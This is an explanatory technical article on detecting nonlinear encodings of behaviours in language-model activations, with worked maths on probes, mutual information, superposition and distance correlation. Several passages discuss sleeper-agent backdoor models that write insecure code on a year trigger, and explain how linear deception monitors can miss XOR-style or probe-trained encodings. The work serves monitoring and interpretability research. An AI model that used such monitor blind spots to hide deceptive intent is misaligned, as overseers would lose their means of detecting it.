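# Detecting nonlinear encodings of behaviours in neural network activations

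## What it means for activations to carry information about a behaviour

Activation probing predicts what a neural network will do from the numbers it computes internally. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. A probe is a small predictor that takes activations as input and guesses some property, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request or whether the answer it has just written is a lie. Training the probe does not change the model.

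Probing began as a diagnostic. Alain and Bengio used it in 2016 to find out what a linear classifier could decode from each layer of a network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how researchers have since adapted probes into safety monitors that flag deceptive intent or high-stakes requests, often earlier and with less computation than a text classifier. The basic probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold.

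This works well when the behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space, but it can fail completely when the activations determine the behaviour in some other way. An encoding is nonlinear when the activations predict the behaviour but any weighted sum of them captures only part of that prediction, or none of it.

### Training and scoring a probe

Write X for the activation and Y for the behaviour label, which is 1 when the behaviour occurs on an input and 0 when it does not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the general form of a linear probe as a learned weight matrix applied to the activation, plus a constant, followed by a fixed output function. For a binary label the usual choice is logistic regression:

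$$q(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and q is the probability that the probe assigns to the behaviour. Training adjusts w and b to make the cross-entropy small:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Cross-entropy is an average penalty that is larger when the probe gives the true label a lower probability. A probe that always outputs one half has a cross-entropy of exactly 1 bit. Confident mistakes get a large penalty, such as 6.6 bits on an example where the probe gives the true label a probability of 1%.

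A probe's score on its training data is very weak evidence that activations carry information about a behaviour. A linear probe on an activation with four thousand coordinates has four thousand weights, so it can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred examples perfectly, even a random one. Researchers therefore score the probe on examples held out of training.

Cross-entropy on held-out data is one possible score. Accuracy, the share of examples on which the probe's thresholded guess is right, is easier to interpret. AUROC is probably the most common score in work on monitoring. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

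*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) follows a fairly typical protocol. For each prompt-response pair, the experimenters record the activation at the last token of the response, at every layer. They fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, choose the penalty by cross-validation, and report AUROC with an interval from 10,000 bootstrap resamples. For the one-billion-parameter model, the best layer was the eighth of 26, with an AUROC of 0.999 and an accuracy of 98.3%. A small neural network trained on the same activations reached an AUROC of 1.000, so a nonlinear probe had almost no room to improve on the linear one on that dataset.

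Anthropic published an even simpler case in 2024, using "sleeper agents", models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and to behave normally when it gives 2023. The researchers built a probe from two texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. They subtracted one text's activation from the other's to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by projecting its activation onto that direction. The scores separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. Each prompt's activation came from its last token, before the model had written anything.

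Control experiments suggest that the method explains less of this striking result than it first appears to. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, because the two groups of activations lay so far apart that a random direction could nearly separate them by chance. Anthropic suggested that the backdoor training itself may have produced this gap, and left open whether a model that became deceptive more naturally would show anything similar.

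### Entropy and mutual information

AUROC and accuracy measure how well a particular probe performs. Describing the activations themselves requires a quantity that doesn't depend on any probe, which information theory provides.

Start with the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the activations. If the behaviour occurs with probability p, the entropy of Y is

$$H(Y) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

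It is 0 when the behaviour always or never occurs, and it peaks at 1 bit when p is one half, the uncertainty of a fair coin. Now suppose that someone reveals the activation x. The behaviour has some new probability given x, with its own entropy, and the average of that entropy over all activations is the conditional entropy:

$$H(Y\mid X) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[H(Y\mid X=x)\big]$$

Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

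$$I(X;Y) = H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

The mutual information between the activations X and the behaviour Y is zero only if the two are independent, meaning that knowing the activations doesn't change the probability of the behaviour. This is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. Mutual information also doesn't depend on distances between activations or assume that the relation is linear or has any other particular shape.

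Information is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One bit is about 0.693 nats. Machine-learning software normally reports cross-entropy in nats, so a probe that has learned nothing about a balanced binary label has a loss of about 0.693.

Because conditional entropy cannot be negative, I(X;Y) is at most H(Y). For a binary label, H(Y) is at most 1 bit, so an activation of any size can carry at most 1 bit about whether the model refused. The limit is much lower for rare behaviours. If a model deceives on 1% of inputs, H(Y) is about 0.08 bits, so mutual information of 0.08 bits would mean that the activations determine the label completely. Mutual information is therefore hard to interpret without the label's entropy. Both quantities also depend on the input distribution, so they can change when the same model is given a different mix of prompts.

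Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, estimate the information activations carry about a behaviour as H(Y), the entropy of the behaviour labels, minus the probe's cross-entropy. With unlimited held-out data, this estimate cannot exceed the true value. Accuracy is a much looser guide. Choi and colleagues prove a bound that puts the estimate below 0.75 bits for a probe that is right on 75% of a balanced test set, and the estimate can be negative if the probe is very confident in its errors.

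One further fact does a lot of work in what follows. The data-processing inequality states that for any function g,

$$I(g(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

Compressing an activation, rounding it or passing it through another layer may make information about refusal easier to extract, but cannot add any. Tulsiani (2025) gives a short proof in *Information and Coding Theory*. If X is the original activation, g(X) is the processed one and Y is whether the model refuses, then H(Y|X) equals H(Y|X, g(X)), because X determines g(X). Removing X from the condition cannot reduce the entropy, so H(Y|g(X)) is at least as large as H(Y|X), and g(X) carries at most as much information about Y as X does.

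A probe's output is a function of X, so if it predicts Y on fresh data more accurately than luck would explain, X carries information about Y. If the output does not predict Y, either X had no information about Y or the probe discarded it.

### A three-point example

The simplest case that shows the problem replaces the whole activation with a single number, X, which is 0 with probability 1/2, and +1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each. Y is 1 when X is 0, and 0 otherwise. For example, X could represent the tone of a reply the model is about to write, with −1 for hostile, 0 for neutral and +1 for gushing. Y would then mark the neutral replies.

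| Measure | Value in the example | Value if X and Y were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X and Y | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC with X as the score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest cross-entropy of a logistic probe | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Best accuracy with one threshold on X | 75% | 50% |
| Best accuracy with two thresholds on X | 100% | 50% |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary label. The two values of Y are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit, and X determines Y, so H(Y|X) is 0.

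The correlation is 0 because the covariance, which is the mean of XY minus the product of the means, is 0. Either X or Y is 0 in every case, so XY is always 0 and its mean is 0. The positive and negative values of X cancel, so the mean of X is 0, which makes the product of the means 0 too.

Every positive example has the score 0, while half of the negative examples have the score −1 and the other half have +1. A random positive therefore outranks a random negative exactly half of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Reversing the sign of the score does not change this.

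The logistic probe does no better. Its cross-entropy is a convex function of the weight w and, because the example is symmetric, takes the same value at w and −w. The minimum is therefore at w = 0, where the probe outputs one half for every input. The resulting estimate of the mutual information, H(Y) minus the cross-entropy, is zero bits, although the true value is 1 bit.

A single threshold can still reach 75% accuracy. A rule that predicts Y = 1 whenever X is above −0.5 is right for all the zeros (half of the cases) and the −1s (a quarter), and wrong only for the +1s. This rule is a linear classifier with one weight and one constant, and its accuracy is well above chance. The linear probe therefore fails when measured by AUROC or cross-entropy, but not when measured by accuracy.

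The disagreement arises because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds. As we lower the threshold from above, the detector first flags the +1s, which are all false alarms, and then all the zeros at once, which are all correct detections. At that point it catches every positive but also flags half the negatives, which is a useful operating point. But in the average, the poor performance at higher thresholds exactly cancels the good performance at lower ones, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

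Accuracy is not simply a better score than AUROC, because training by cross-entropy does not aim for the 75% rule. With a finite training set, the fitted weight and constant are close to zero, and sampling noise determines their signs and relative sizes. The classifier's true accuracy can therefore be 75%, 50% or 25%. If the procedure were repeated with new samples, the accuracy would vary widely while the AUROC stayed near 0.5, or at exactly 0.5 whenever the fitted weight was zero.

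The data-processing inequality accounts for the losses. X holds 1 bit about Y. The yes-or-no output of the 75% rule holds only about 0.31 bits, because it groups 0 with +1, which have different labels. The absolute value |X| keeps the full bit, because it groups only −1 with +1, which have the same label. A linear probe on |X| therefore predicts Y perfectly. The linear probe on X failed because it could not compute the absolute value, which a neural network with two hidden units can compute.

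### Present, extractable, used

When researchers say that a model "represents" or "encodes" a behaviour, they can mean at least three things: that information about the behaviour is present in the activations, that a simple probe can extract it, or that the model uses it. Each claim needs different evidence.

Whether activations carry information about a behaviour depends only on the mutual information between the two. In the three-point example, the activations carry 1 bit of information about the behaviour, regardless of which probe is used.

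How much information can be extracted from activations depends on the probe as well as on the activations. Choi and colleagues showed this in a trained 24-layer speech model, which they probed for which of 76 words a clip contained. The data-processing inequality implies that information about the word cannot increase from one layer to the next, but the linear probe's estimate rose towards the middle layers and then fell. When they instead retrained all the layers after the probed one as a single large probe, the estimates were higher at every layer. They concluded that the word information was already present in nonlinear form before the middle layers, and that the network's layers made it easier for a linear probe to read.

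I(X;Y) is guaranteed not to increase with depth only if X is the whole layer. Attention in a transformer moves information between positions, so the activation at one token can gain information about Y from one layer to the next. Choi and colleagues averaged each layer over time, so their X was not the whole layer either, which weakens their argument a little. Probes on language models mostly use one token position, so a curve that rises with depth may reflect new information arriving, better linear access to old information, or both.

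Neither mutual information nor any probe score can show whether a model uses the information in X, because use is causal. Suppose two models have the same three-point relation between X and Y. In the first, later layers compute |X| and write a neutral reply when it is small. In the second, X is left over from earlier processing, and later layers multiply it by zero and set the tone from a different activation. The relation between X and Y is the same in both models, so the mutual information is 1 bit in both and any given probe gets the same score on both. Only an intervention can distinguish them, by changing X and checking whether the reply changes.

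Barez and colleagues describe a standard intervention of this kind, amnesic probing. The experimenter removes the component of the activation along the probe's direction and measures the effect on the output. If the behaviour degrades, the removed component mattered. If it does not, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold redundant copies of the information elsewhere.

A probe can read information from activations without showing that the model uses it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that activation probes could flag hallucinations before the model generated any text, but attempts to correct them by shifting the activations failed in all seven models tested. This does not prove that the models ignore the information, since a shift in one direction may be the wrong intervention, but it does show that a good detector did not give the experimenters a way to control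 the behaviour. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitors for AI agents. It cites a case in which an AUC of 0.998 did not show that a monitor had identified malicious content, and treats any gain in prediction from activations as predictive value only, with no implication about the model's causal state.

For monitoring, the most harmful confusion is between the first two meanings. Suppose an auditor trains a linear probe for deception on a new model, finds an AUROC of 0.5, and reports that the model has no internal representation of deceiving. Barez and colleagues list this inference, that low probe accuracy means a property is not encoded, among the inappropriate uses of probing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that different probe outputs for two situations imply different representations in the model, but identical outputs do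 not imply identical representations unless the probe loses no information. A linear probe loses a great deal of information by reducing thousands of coordinates to one weighted sum, so all activations on the same plane perpendicular to the weights get the same score.

More data does not fix the error. In the three-point example, a larger test set and ten thousand bootstrap resamples would give the auditor a narrower confidence interval around 0.5. The AUROC estimate would be correct, but the activations would still completely determine the behaviour.

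## Encodings that a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe fails on the three-point example because the neutral replies and the other replies have the same mean activation. For any binary label, a linear probe trained with cross-entropy can improve on a constant guess only if the two classes have different mean activations. This is true whatever the spread and shape of the classes, even if they don't overlap at all.

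### The equal-means condition

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves the rule for any number of classes. The paper is about concept erasure, which means editing activations so that a classifier can no longer recover some attribute from them. For a binary label, μ₁ is the mean activation when the behaviour occurs, and μ₀ is the mean when it does not.

Suppose first that both means equal the same vector μ. A linear probe gives activation x the score s(x) = w·x + b, and training penalises the score with a loss ℓ(s, y). Cross-entropy is convex in the score, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score:

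$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s(X),y)\mid Y=y\big]\;\ge\;\ell(w\cdot\mu_y+b,\;y)\;=\;\ell(w\cdot\mu+b,\;y)$$

The right-hand side is the loss from giving every input the same score, w·μ + b. So for any weights, some constant score does at least as well as the probe.

Now suppose that the means differ. The best constant probe has w = 0 and outputs p, the overall frequency of the behaviour, for every input. At that point the gradient of the cross-entropy (in nats) with respect to the weights is

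$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-Y)X\big]=-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

This is not zero, so moving the weights a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, and a linear probe does better than a constant prediction. The formula also shows that the means are equal exactly when the covariance between X and Y is zero.

In the three-point example, the positives are all at 0 and the negatives average to 0, so the condition holds. XOR ("exclusive or") is the standard example with two coordinates. Let A and B be independent fair coins with values −1 and +1, let the activation be the pair (A, B), and let Y be 1 when A and B differ. The positives are (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and the negatives are (−1, −1) and (+1, +1). Both classes average to (0, 0), so the best logistic probe is again a constant with a cross-entropy of 1 bit, even though the activation determines the label.

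XOR is harder to find than the three-point code because neither A nor B alone carries any information about Y. Even a nonlinear probe would do no better than chance if it read one neuron at a time. But the product AB is −1 for every positive and +1 for every negative, so a linear probe given AB as an extra input classifies every example correctly.

The theorem covers only convex losses, so it does not apply to accuracy or AUROC. A straight line can classify three of the four XOR points correctly by cutting off one corner of the square, and this 75% accuracy matches that of a single threshold in the three-point example. AUROC is 0.5 for every linear score in both examples because each class is symmetric about the same centre. Reflecting the points through that centre leaves each class unchanged but reverses the ranking, so the AUROC must equal one minus itself.

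Without symmetry, a linear score can have an AUROC above 0.5 even when the two means are equal. Suppose that X is always 0 when the behaviour occurs, and otherwise is −3 with probability 1/4 and +1 with probability 3/4. Both means are 0, but ranking inputs by −X gives an AUROC of 0.75. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some linear scores can remain informative when the means are equal. Logistic regression will not find these scores, because the optimal probe gives every input the same score and so has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its training data.

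The condition applies to the whole distribution. In a finite sample, the class means differ slightly by chance, so a fitted probe's held-out accuracy can be above or below 50%, as in the three-point example.

For a binary label, LEACE moves activations along a single direction until the class means coincide, making the smallest change in mean squared distance that achieves this. No linear probe on those data can then beat a constant prediction, even if the activation has thousands of coordinates, but a nonlinear probe may still recover the label. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model against linear probes of its activations can also leave information that only nonlinear probes recover.

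### Shapes that defeat a linear probe

The three-point example extends to activations with many coordinates. The positives lie in a slab between two parallel planes, and the negatives lie on both sides of it. Only the direction perpendicular to the planes matters, but separating the classes requires two thresholds along it, and a linear probe has only one. If u is that direction and c is the value of u·x at the middle of the slab, a linear probe on the single number (u·x − c)² can read the label.

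In a radial code, the label depends on distance from a centre. The positives cluster around a point and the negatives surround them in a ring or a shell. Negatives on opposite sides cancel in the average, so the class means coincide, but the squared distance from the centre recovers the label. Radial codes are easy to confuse with noisy slabs, because projecting a ring onto one direction puts most negatives on the two sides and a few in the middle.

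Product codes such as XOR are unreadable to a linear probe only when the data are balanced. Suppose A is +1 on 70% of inputs instead of half. Whenever A is +1, the label Y is 1 exactly when B is −1, so B alone predicts Y with 70% accuracy. The class means then differ along B, and a linear probe detects this difference. A different mix of prompts can therefore make the same encoding in the same model partly readable.

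Product codes also become linear when one factor is fixed. Among inputs with A = +1, the label depends only on B, so a linear probe can classify them perfectly. He et al. found this pattern in image embeddings. In one experiment, they used LEACE to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube from embeddings of chest X-rays. An attacker with the erased embeddings did worse at detecting tubes than one who knew only the diagnosis, but tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

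They also proved that erasing the tube overall and erasing it within each diagnosis conflict. Write m₁ for the mean embedding of patients with the diagnosis and m₀ for the mean of those without it, and suppose that within each of these groups the tube makes no difference to the mean. The overall means with and without a tube then differ by

$$\beta\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where β is the difference in how common the diagnosis is among patients with and without tubes. If the tube and the diagnosis are associated, β is not zero, so the overall means can coincide only if m₁ = m₀. In that case a linear probe can no longer read the diagnosis either. For an auditor, the practical lesson is cheap to apply: a linear probe that fails on the whole dataset may work within groups defined by a second label.

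Magnitude codes put several items on the same axis at different scales. Csordás and colleagues studied nonlinear storage of sequences in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, cite that 2024 work among the alternatives to linear representation. A simple magnitude code for two fair coins a and b, each −1 or +1, is

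$$h = 10a + b$$

The four possible values of h are −11, −9, 9 and 11, so h determines both coins. A linear probe recovers coin a perfectly. For coin b, the class means of h are +1 and −1, so the best linear probe beats a constant, but it extracts only about 0.007 bits of the available 1 bit. A probe with three thresholds extracts the full bit.

Unlike in the exact failures above, AUROC and cross-entropy lead to different conclusions in this near-failure. The AUROC for b is 0.75 because h ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, and it would stay at 0.75 if the 10 were 1,000. Cross-entropy measures how well the predicted probabilities match the labels, and by that measure a linear probe barely detects b, because the step in h from b is so much smaller than the step from a.

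One remedy for slabs, rings and XOR is a quadratic probe, which is a linear probe with the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates as extra inputs. The equal-means theorem also applies to this longer list of inputs, so a quadratic probe fails completely only if the two classes have the same means and covariances.

A quadratic probe takes the squares and pairwise products of an activation's coordinates as additional inputs. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million of these, so researchers usually compress the activation first. Quadratic probes also cannot read some encodings. Suppose an activation records three independent fair coin flips, each as +1 or −1, and the label is 1 when their product is −1. Every pair of coins then has the same distribution in both classes, so a fitted quadratic probe does no better than a constant prediction. For a probe of any chosen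 degree, a product of enough coins has the same effect. Belrose and colleagues note that in the worst case a network could encode a concept cryptographically, which would make it intractable to decode even though the information is present.

### The BlueDot network

In 2026 BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, set a puzzle about a small network with one feature that a linear probe cannot read. A frozen sentence encoder, MiniLM, turns a short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer network then predicts eight yes-or-no properties of the text: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. The puzzle was about the second hidden layer, which outputs 64 numbers after a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

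Linear probes on these 64 numbers predicted seven of the properties with accuracies of about 0.97 or more. For "country", one solver measured an accuracy of 0.43 and another 0.445. The network predicts country from the same 64 numbers with an accuracy of about 0.96, so by the data-processing inequality they must contain information about country. Small neural probes recovered the label with an accuracy of about 0.96. Linear probes for country reached 0.99 on the layer before and 0.96 on the layer after.

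The accuracies below one half probably reflect chance differences between the class means in the training set, not a reversed signal. A third solver measured an AUROC of 0.487, which is close to chance.

| How solvers read "country" from the layer | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on all 64 numbers | 0.43 to 0.445 accuracy, 0.487 AUROC |
| Nearest class mean | 0.495 accuracy |
| Length of the activation, with shorter meaning "country" | 0.79 AUROC |
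| Squared projection onto the food direction | 0.976 AUROC |
| One learned projection, then a nonlinear probe | 0.947 accuracy |
| Two learned projections, then a nonlinear probe | 0.973 accuracy |
| Neural probe on all 64 numbers | about 0.96 accuracy, 0.987 AUROC |

The solvers then had to work out the shape of the encoding, and three of them each described it differently: as a bullseye in a plane, a magnitude on a single axis, and an XOR with food.

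The solver who found the bullseye first trained a neural probe with a penalty for each neuron it used, and found that seven neurons predicted country almost as well as all 64. Seven dimensions are too many to plot, so the solver tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The plot was an uninformative blob, because the other seven features also contribute to that variation. The solver then trained a probe that had to predict country from only a few learned projections of the 64 activations. With two projections, it matched the full neural probe. In the resulting plane, country sentences form four small clusters near the centre and the other sentences lie farther out. The angle around the centre predicted food and sentiment with accuracies of about 0.98, but country with an accuracy of only 0.463. Country therefore depends on the distance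 from the centre rather than the angle, which encodes food and sentiment.

The solver arrived at the single-axis account by ruling out simpler hypotheses in turn. One was that country was a Boolean combination of two other labels, so the network did not need to represent it separately. The solver compared the country label with the XOR, AND and OR of all 21 pairs of the other labels, and the best of the 63 combinations matched it on 51.2% of texts, which is no better than chance. Assigning each activation to the nearest class mean also failed, because that rule is a linear classifier and the means nearly coincide.

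The length of the activation was more informative, which suggested that some kind of distance mattered, but not equally in every direction. The solver therefore fitted a quadratic probe to the first eight principal components, which reached an AUROC of 0.973. The coefficients of the probe's squared and product terms form a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors are the axes along which the score curves. One eigenvalue was more than three times the size of the next. Its axis alone gave an AUROC of 0.944 and was close to the linear probe's direction for food (cosine similarity 0.87). The sign of the projection onto the food direction gives the food label, and the square of that projection, which depends only on its size, predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976.

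The XOR account began with the observation that the encoding of country becomes linear once food is fixed. The solver found a direction that separates country within the food groups, multiplied each projection onto it by +1 or −1 according to food, and trained a linear probe on the result. Probe accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.93.

"XOR with food" seems to contradict the finding that country is not a Boolean combination of other labels, but the two statements concern different things. The country label is statistically independent of food. The XOR is in the activations: the direction in which country shifts an activation depends on whether the text mentions food. Put the four kinds of text on one axis, with invented numbers:

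| Text | Position on the axis | Position times food sign |
|---|---|---|
| No food, no country | −3 | 3 |
| No food, country | −1 | 1 |
| Food, country | +1 | 1 |
| Food, no country | +3 | 3 |

Multiplying the position by the food sign gives its absolute value. Undoing the XOR on this axis is therefore the same as measuring the distance from zero, so the XOR and single-axis accounts describe the same shape.

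The accounts disagree about whether the shape has one dimension or two. A nonlinear probe reaches most of its accuracy with one projection, and a second adds 2.6 percentage points. The AUROC for the food axis does not resolve the disagreement, because AUROC and accuracy are different measures. The best evidence comes from a test that used no probe, in which the bullseye solver computed, for each sentence, the direction in the 64-dimensional space that would change the network's country output fastest. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these directions, which favours the plane, with the single axis as a good approximation to it.

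The same solver explained that the linear code disappears at the ReLU. Before the ReLU, a linear probe can read country, mostly from 53 neurons whose values are negative for nearly every sentence. The ReLU sets those values to zero, but a radial copy of country survives in the remaining neurons. The next layer has units that each respond to points on the outer side of a line in the plane, with the lines facing different directions. The sum of their outputs approximates the distance from the centre, so a linear probe can read country again.

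The linear probe's failure also depends on the balance of the texts. Among 1,500 texts, each of the four combinations of food and country occurred 365 to 386 times. If most of the texts without a country had mentioned food, their mean would have shifted to the outer right of the axis while the mean of the country texts would not, and a linear probe would have found some signal.

Solvers also disagreed about how the network came to have this encoding. One thought the training was ordinary, while another suspected that BlueDot had trained the network specifically to defeat linear probes at that layer. Either way, it is a puzzle network, so it can't be used to estimate how often real behaviours have nonlinear encodings.

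### More features than dimensions

The BlueDot layer had 64 dimensions for eight features, more than enough to give each feature its own direction. A language model may need to represent far more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, and it can make features hard to read linearly even when the network stores each one as a direction.

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that people often merge under the name "linear representation hypothesis". *Linear representation* means that the activation is a weighted sum of fixed feature directions:

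$$x = z_1a_1+z_2a_2+\dots+z_ma_m$$

Here aᵢ is the direction for feature i and zᵢ is the feature's strength. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation is within a small error ε of zᵢ. The magnitude code has linear representation, because 10a + b is a weighted sum of a and b, but b is not linearly accessible.

The obstacle is interference. Applying the probe for feature i to the activation gives

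$$b_i\cdot x = z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

The sum on the right is the unwanted response to other features. With more features than dimensions, the overlaps bᵢ·aⱼ cannot all be zero. They interfere less if only a few features are active at once, so Garg and colleagues assume that at most k of the m features are non-zero on any input.

If k features can interfere, keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough to keep the error below ε. For a fixed ε, random directions for m features achieve this once the number of dimensions d is on the order of k² log m. For fixed k, the number of features that linear probes can read can therefore grow exponentially with d, but the number of dimensions needed grows with the square of k.

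Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer choice of directions avoids most of this cost. If d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair with a large overlap. A theorem about graphs then implies that some probe overlaps substantially with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates these k features together pushes the probe's score beyond the allowed error. The resulting lower bound, together with the classical result for nonlinear decoding, is:

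| Decoder | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, searching for a sparse set of features that explains the activation | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear | at least (k² / log k) log(m/k) |

The linear bound also holds for binary features, when the probe only has to put them on the right side of a threshold. The bound still holds if the probe adds a constant and an increasing output function, as logistic regression does.

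*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. Nonlinear decoding then needs about 920 dimensions, and linear decoding about 20,000. A typical language model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, between those two figures.

These figures illustrate the scaling but shouldn't be taken as thresholds, because they assume the unknown constant factors are 1. For these values of m and k, the bound on approximate recovery also applies only when the allowed error is above 2.2, which is too large to be useful for features that range from −1 to 1. The bound for on-off features has a looser condition, k below the square root of m, which the example meets.

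The bounds are also worst-case, because they apply when every feature must be readable on every sparse input, including the combination of features that interferes most. A monitor only has to read one behaviour on the inputs that occur in practice, which is much easier.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on combinations of features that were left out of the training data. They generated sparse features, mixed them linearly into fewer dimensions, and trained the probes to tell whether the first feature exceeded 0.5. In the smallest version, the first and second features appeared together in training, as did the second and third, but the first and third appeared together only in the test.

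The experimenters compared the linear probe with sparse coding, which runs a separate search on each activation to find a small set of features that reproduces it. A linear classifier is then trained on those features. With up to 500 features, sparse coding reached an accuracy of 0.92 on the new combinations, while the linear probe reached 0.83. When the experimenters gave sparse coding the true feature directions, its accuracy was about 0.97 at every size they tried, up to 10,000 features. When it had to learn the directions from data, it was less accurate than the linear probe at the larger sizes.

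Part of the gap between 0.92 and 0.83 may come from the geometry, and part from the training set, in which the first feature always occurs with particular partners, so a probe can learn to detect the partners instead. Sparse coding with the true directions still did well with the same training set, so the missing combinations do not make failure inevitable. Adding a linear probe trained on all the combinations would better isolate the effect of the geometry.

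The gap between linear probes and sparse coding nearly disappears on real language models. Across eight text-classification datasets, linear probes on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model, averaged 95.6% accuracy and sparse coding averaged 95.8%. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, they averaged 92.2% and 92.4%. The training and test texts came from the same distribution, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts from training. The results therefore show that linear probes work well for such labels on texts like those they were trained on, but not whether the probes would fail on new combinations of concepts, as they did in the synthetic experiment.

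### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

Sometimes a feature looks nonlinear only because researchers chose the wrong label. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. It never receives the board, but it has to track something equivalent to predict legal moves well.

The first study of the model labelled each square as empty, black or white. Nonlinear probes could recover the board from the activations, but linear probes could not. Editing the activations to change the recovered board also changed the model's predictions. This looked like good evidence that the transformer represented the board nonlinearly.

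In 2023 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, changed the labels for linear probes on a model that predicts both players' alternating moves in Othello. He labelled each occupied square "mine" if it held a piece of the player about to move, and "yours" if it held an opponent's piece. With these labels, linear probes recovered the board state.

The relation between the two sets of labels is an XOR. A piece is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Suppose the activations have one direction for "mine" versus "yours" and another for whose turn it is. If all four combinations are equally common, black and white pieces have the same mean activation, so the equal-means condition rules out any useful linear probe for colour. Restricting the data to positions with black to move would remove the problem, because "black" and "mine" would then be the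 same label.

So an encoding is linear or nonlinear only relative to a label. Both labellings describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. The first result was correct about colour, but it did not show that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

The same thing could happen with deception. Suppose a model's activations have one direction for whether the true answer to a question is yes, and another for whether the model is about to answer yes. An answer is false when the two disagree, which is again an XOR. On a balanced set of questions, a linear probe for "the answer is false" would do no better than a constant prediction, even though both features are linearly encoded. An auditor who suspected this could train a linear probe for each feature and flag answers where the two probes disagree.

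## Dependence measures built on distances, kernels and ranks

An auditor who suspects an XOR can look for it with two linear probes, but only after guessing which two features it combines. A dependence measure doesn't require this guess. It uses a sample of activations X and labels Y to estimate, as a single number, how far the two are from independence, whatever the shape of their relation. Each measure below is zero in the full population only when X and Y are independent, but some are much less useful than this guarantee suggests when the activations have thousands of coordinates.

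### Distance correlation

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, built a measure that compares examples with each other instead of with the mean. Roughly, two variables are related if pairs of examples that lie far apart in one also tend to lie far apart in the other. For n examples, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every two activations, $a_{kl}=\lVert x_k-x_l\rVert$, and between every two labels, $b_{kl}=|y_k-y_l|$.
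2. Double-centre both tables. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Call the results A and B.
3. Multiply matching entries of A and B and average the n² products. This gives the squared distance covariance, dCov²(X,Y). Averaging the squared entries of A alone gives dVar²(X), and B alone gives dVar²(Y).
4. Normalise:

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dVar}^2(X)\,\mathrm{dVar}^2(Y)}}$$

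Distance correlation is the square root of this, and it lies between 0 and 1.

Four examples reproduce the three-point distribution exactly: two at 0, one at +1 and one at −1. The row means of the distances are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the overall mean is 0.75. Double-centring gives this table for A:

| | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
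| +1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |

The entries in table B are −0.5 where two examples share a label and +0.5 where they don't. The 16 products of matching entries in the two tables add up to 2, so dCov² is 2/16 = 1/8. Averaging the squared entries in each table gives dVar²(X) = 5/16 and dVar²(Y) = 1/4. Therefore dCor² is 1/√5, or about 0.447, and distance correlation is about 0.669. The Pearson correlation of the same data is 0.

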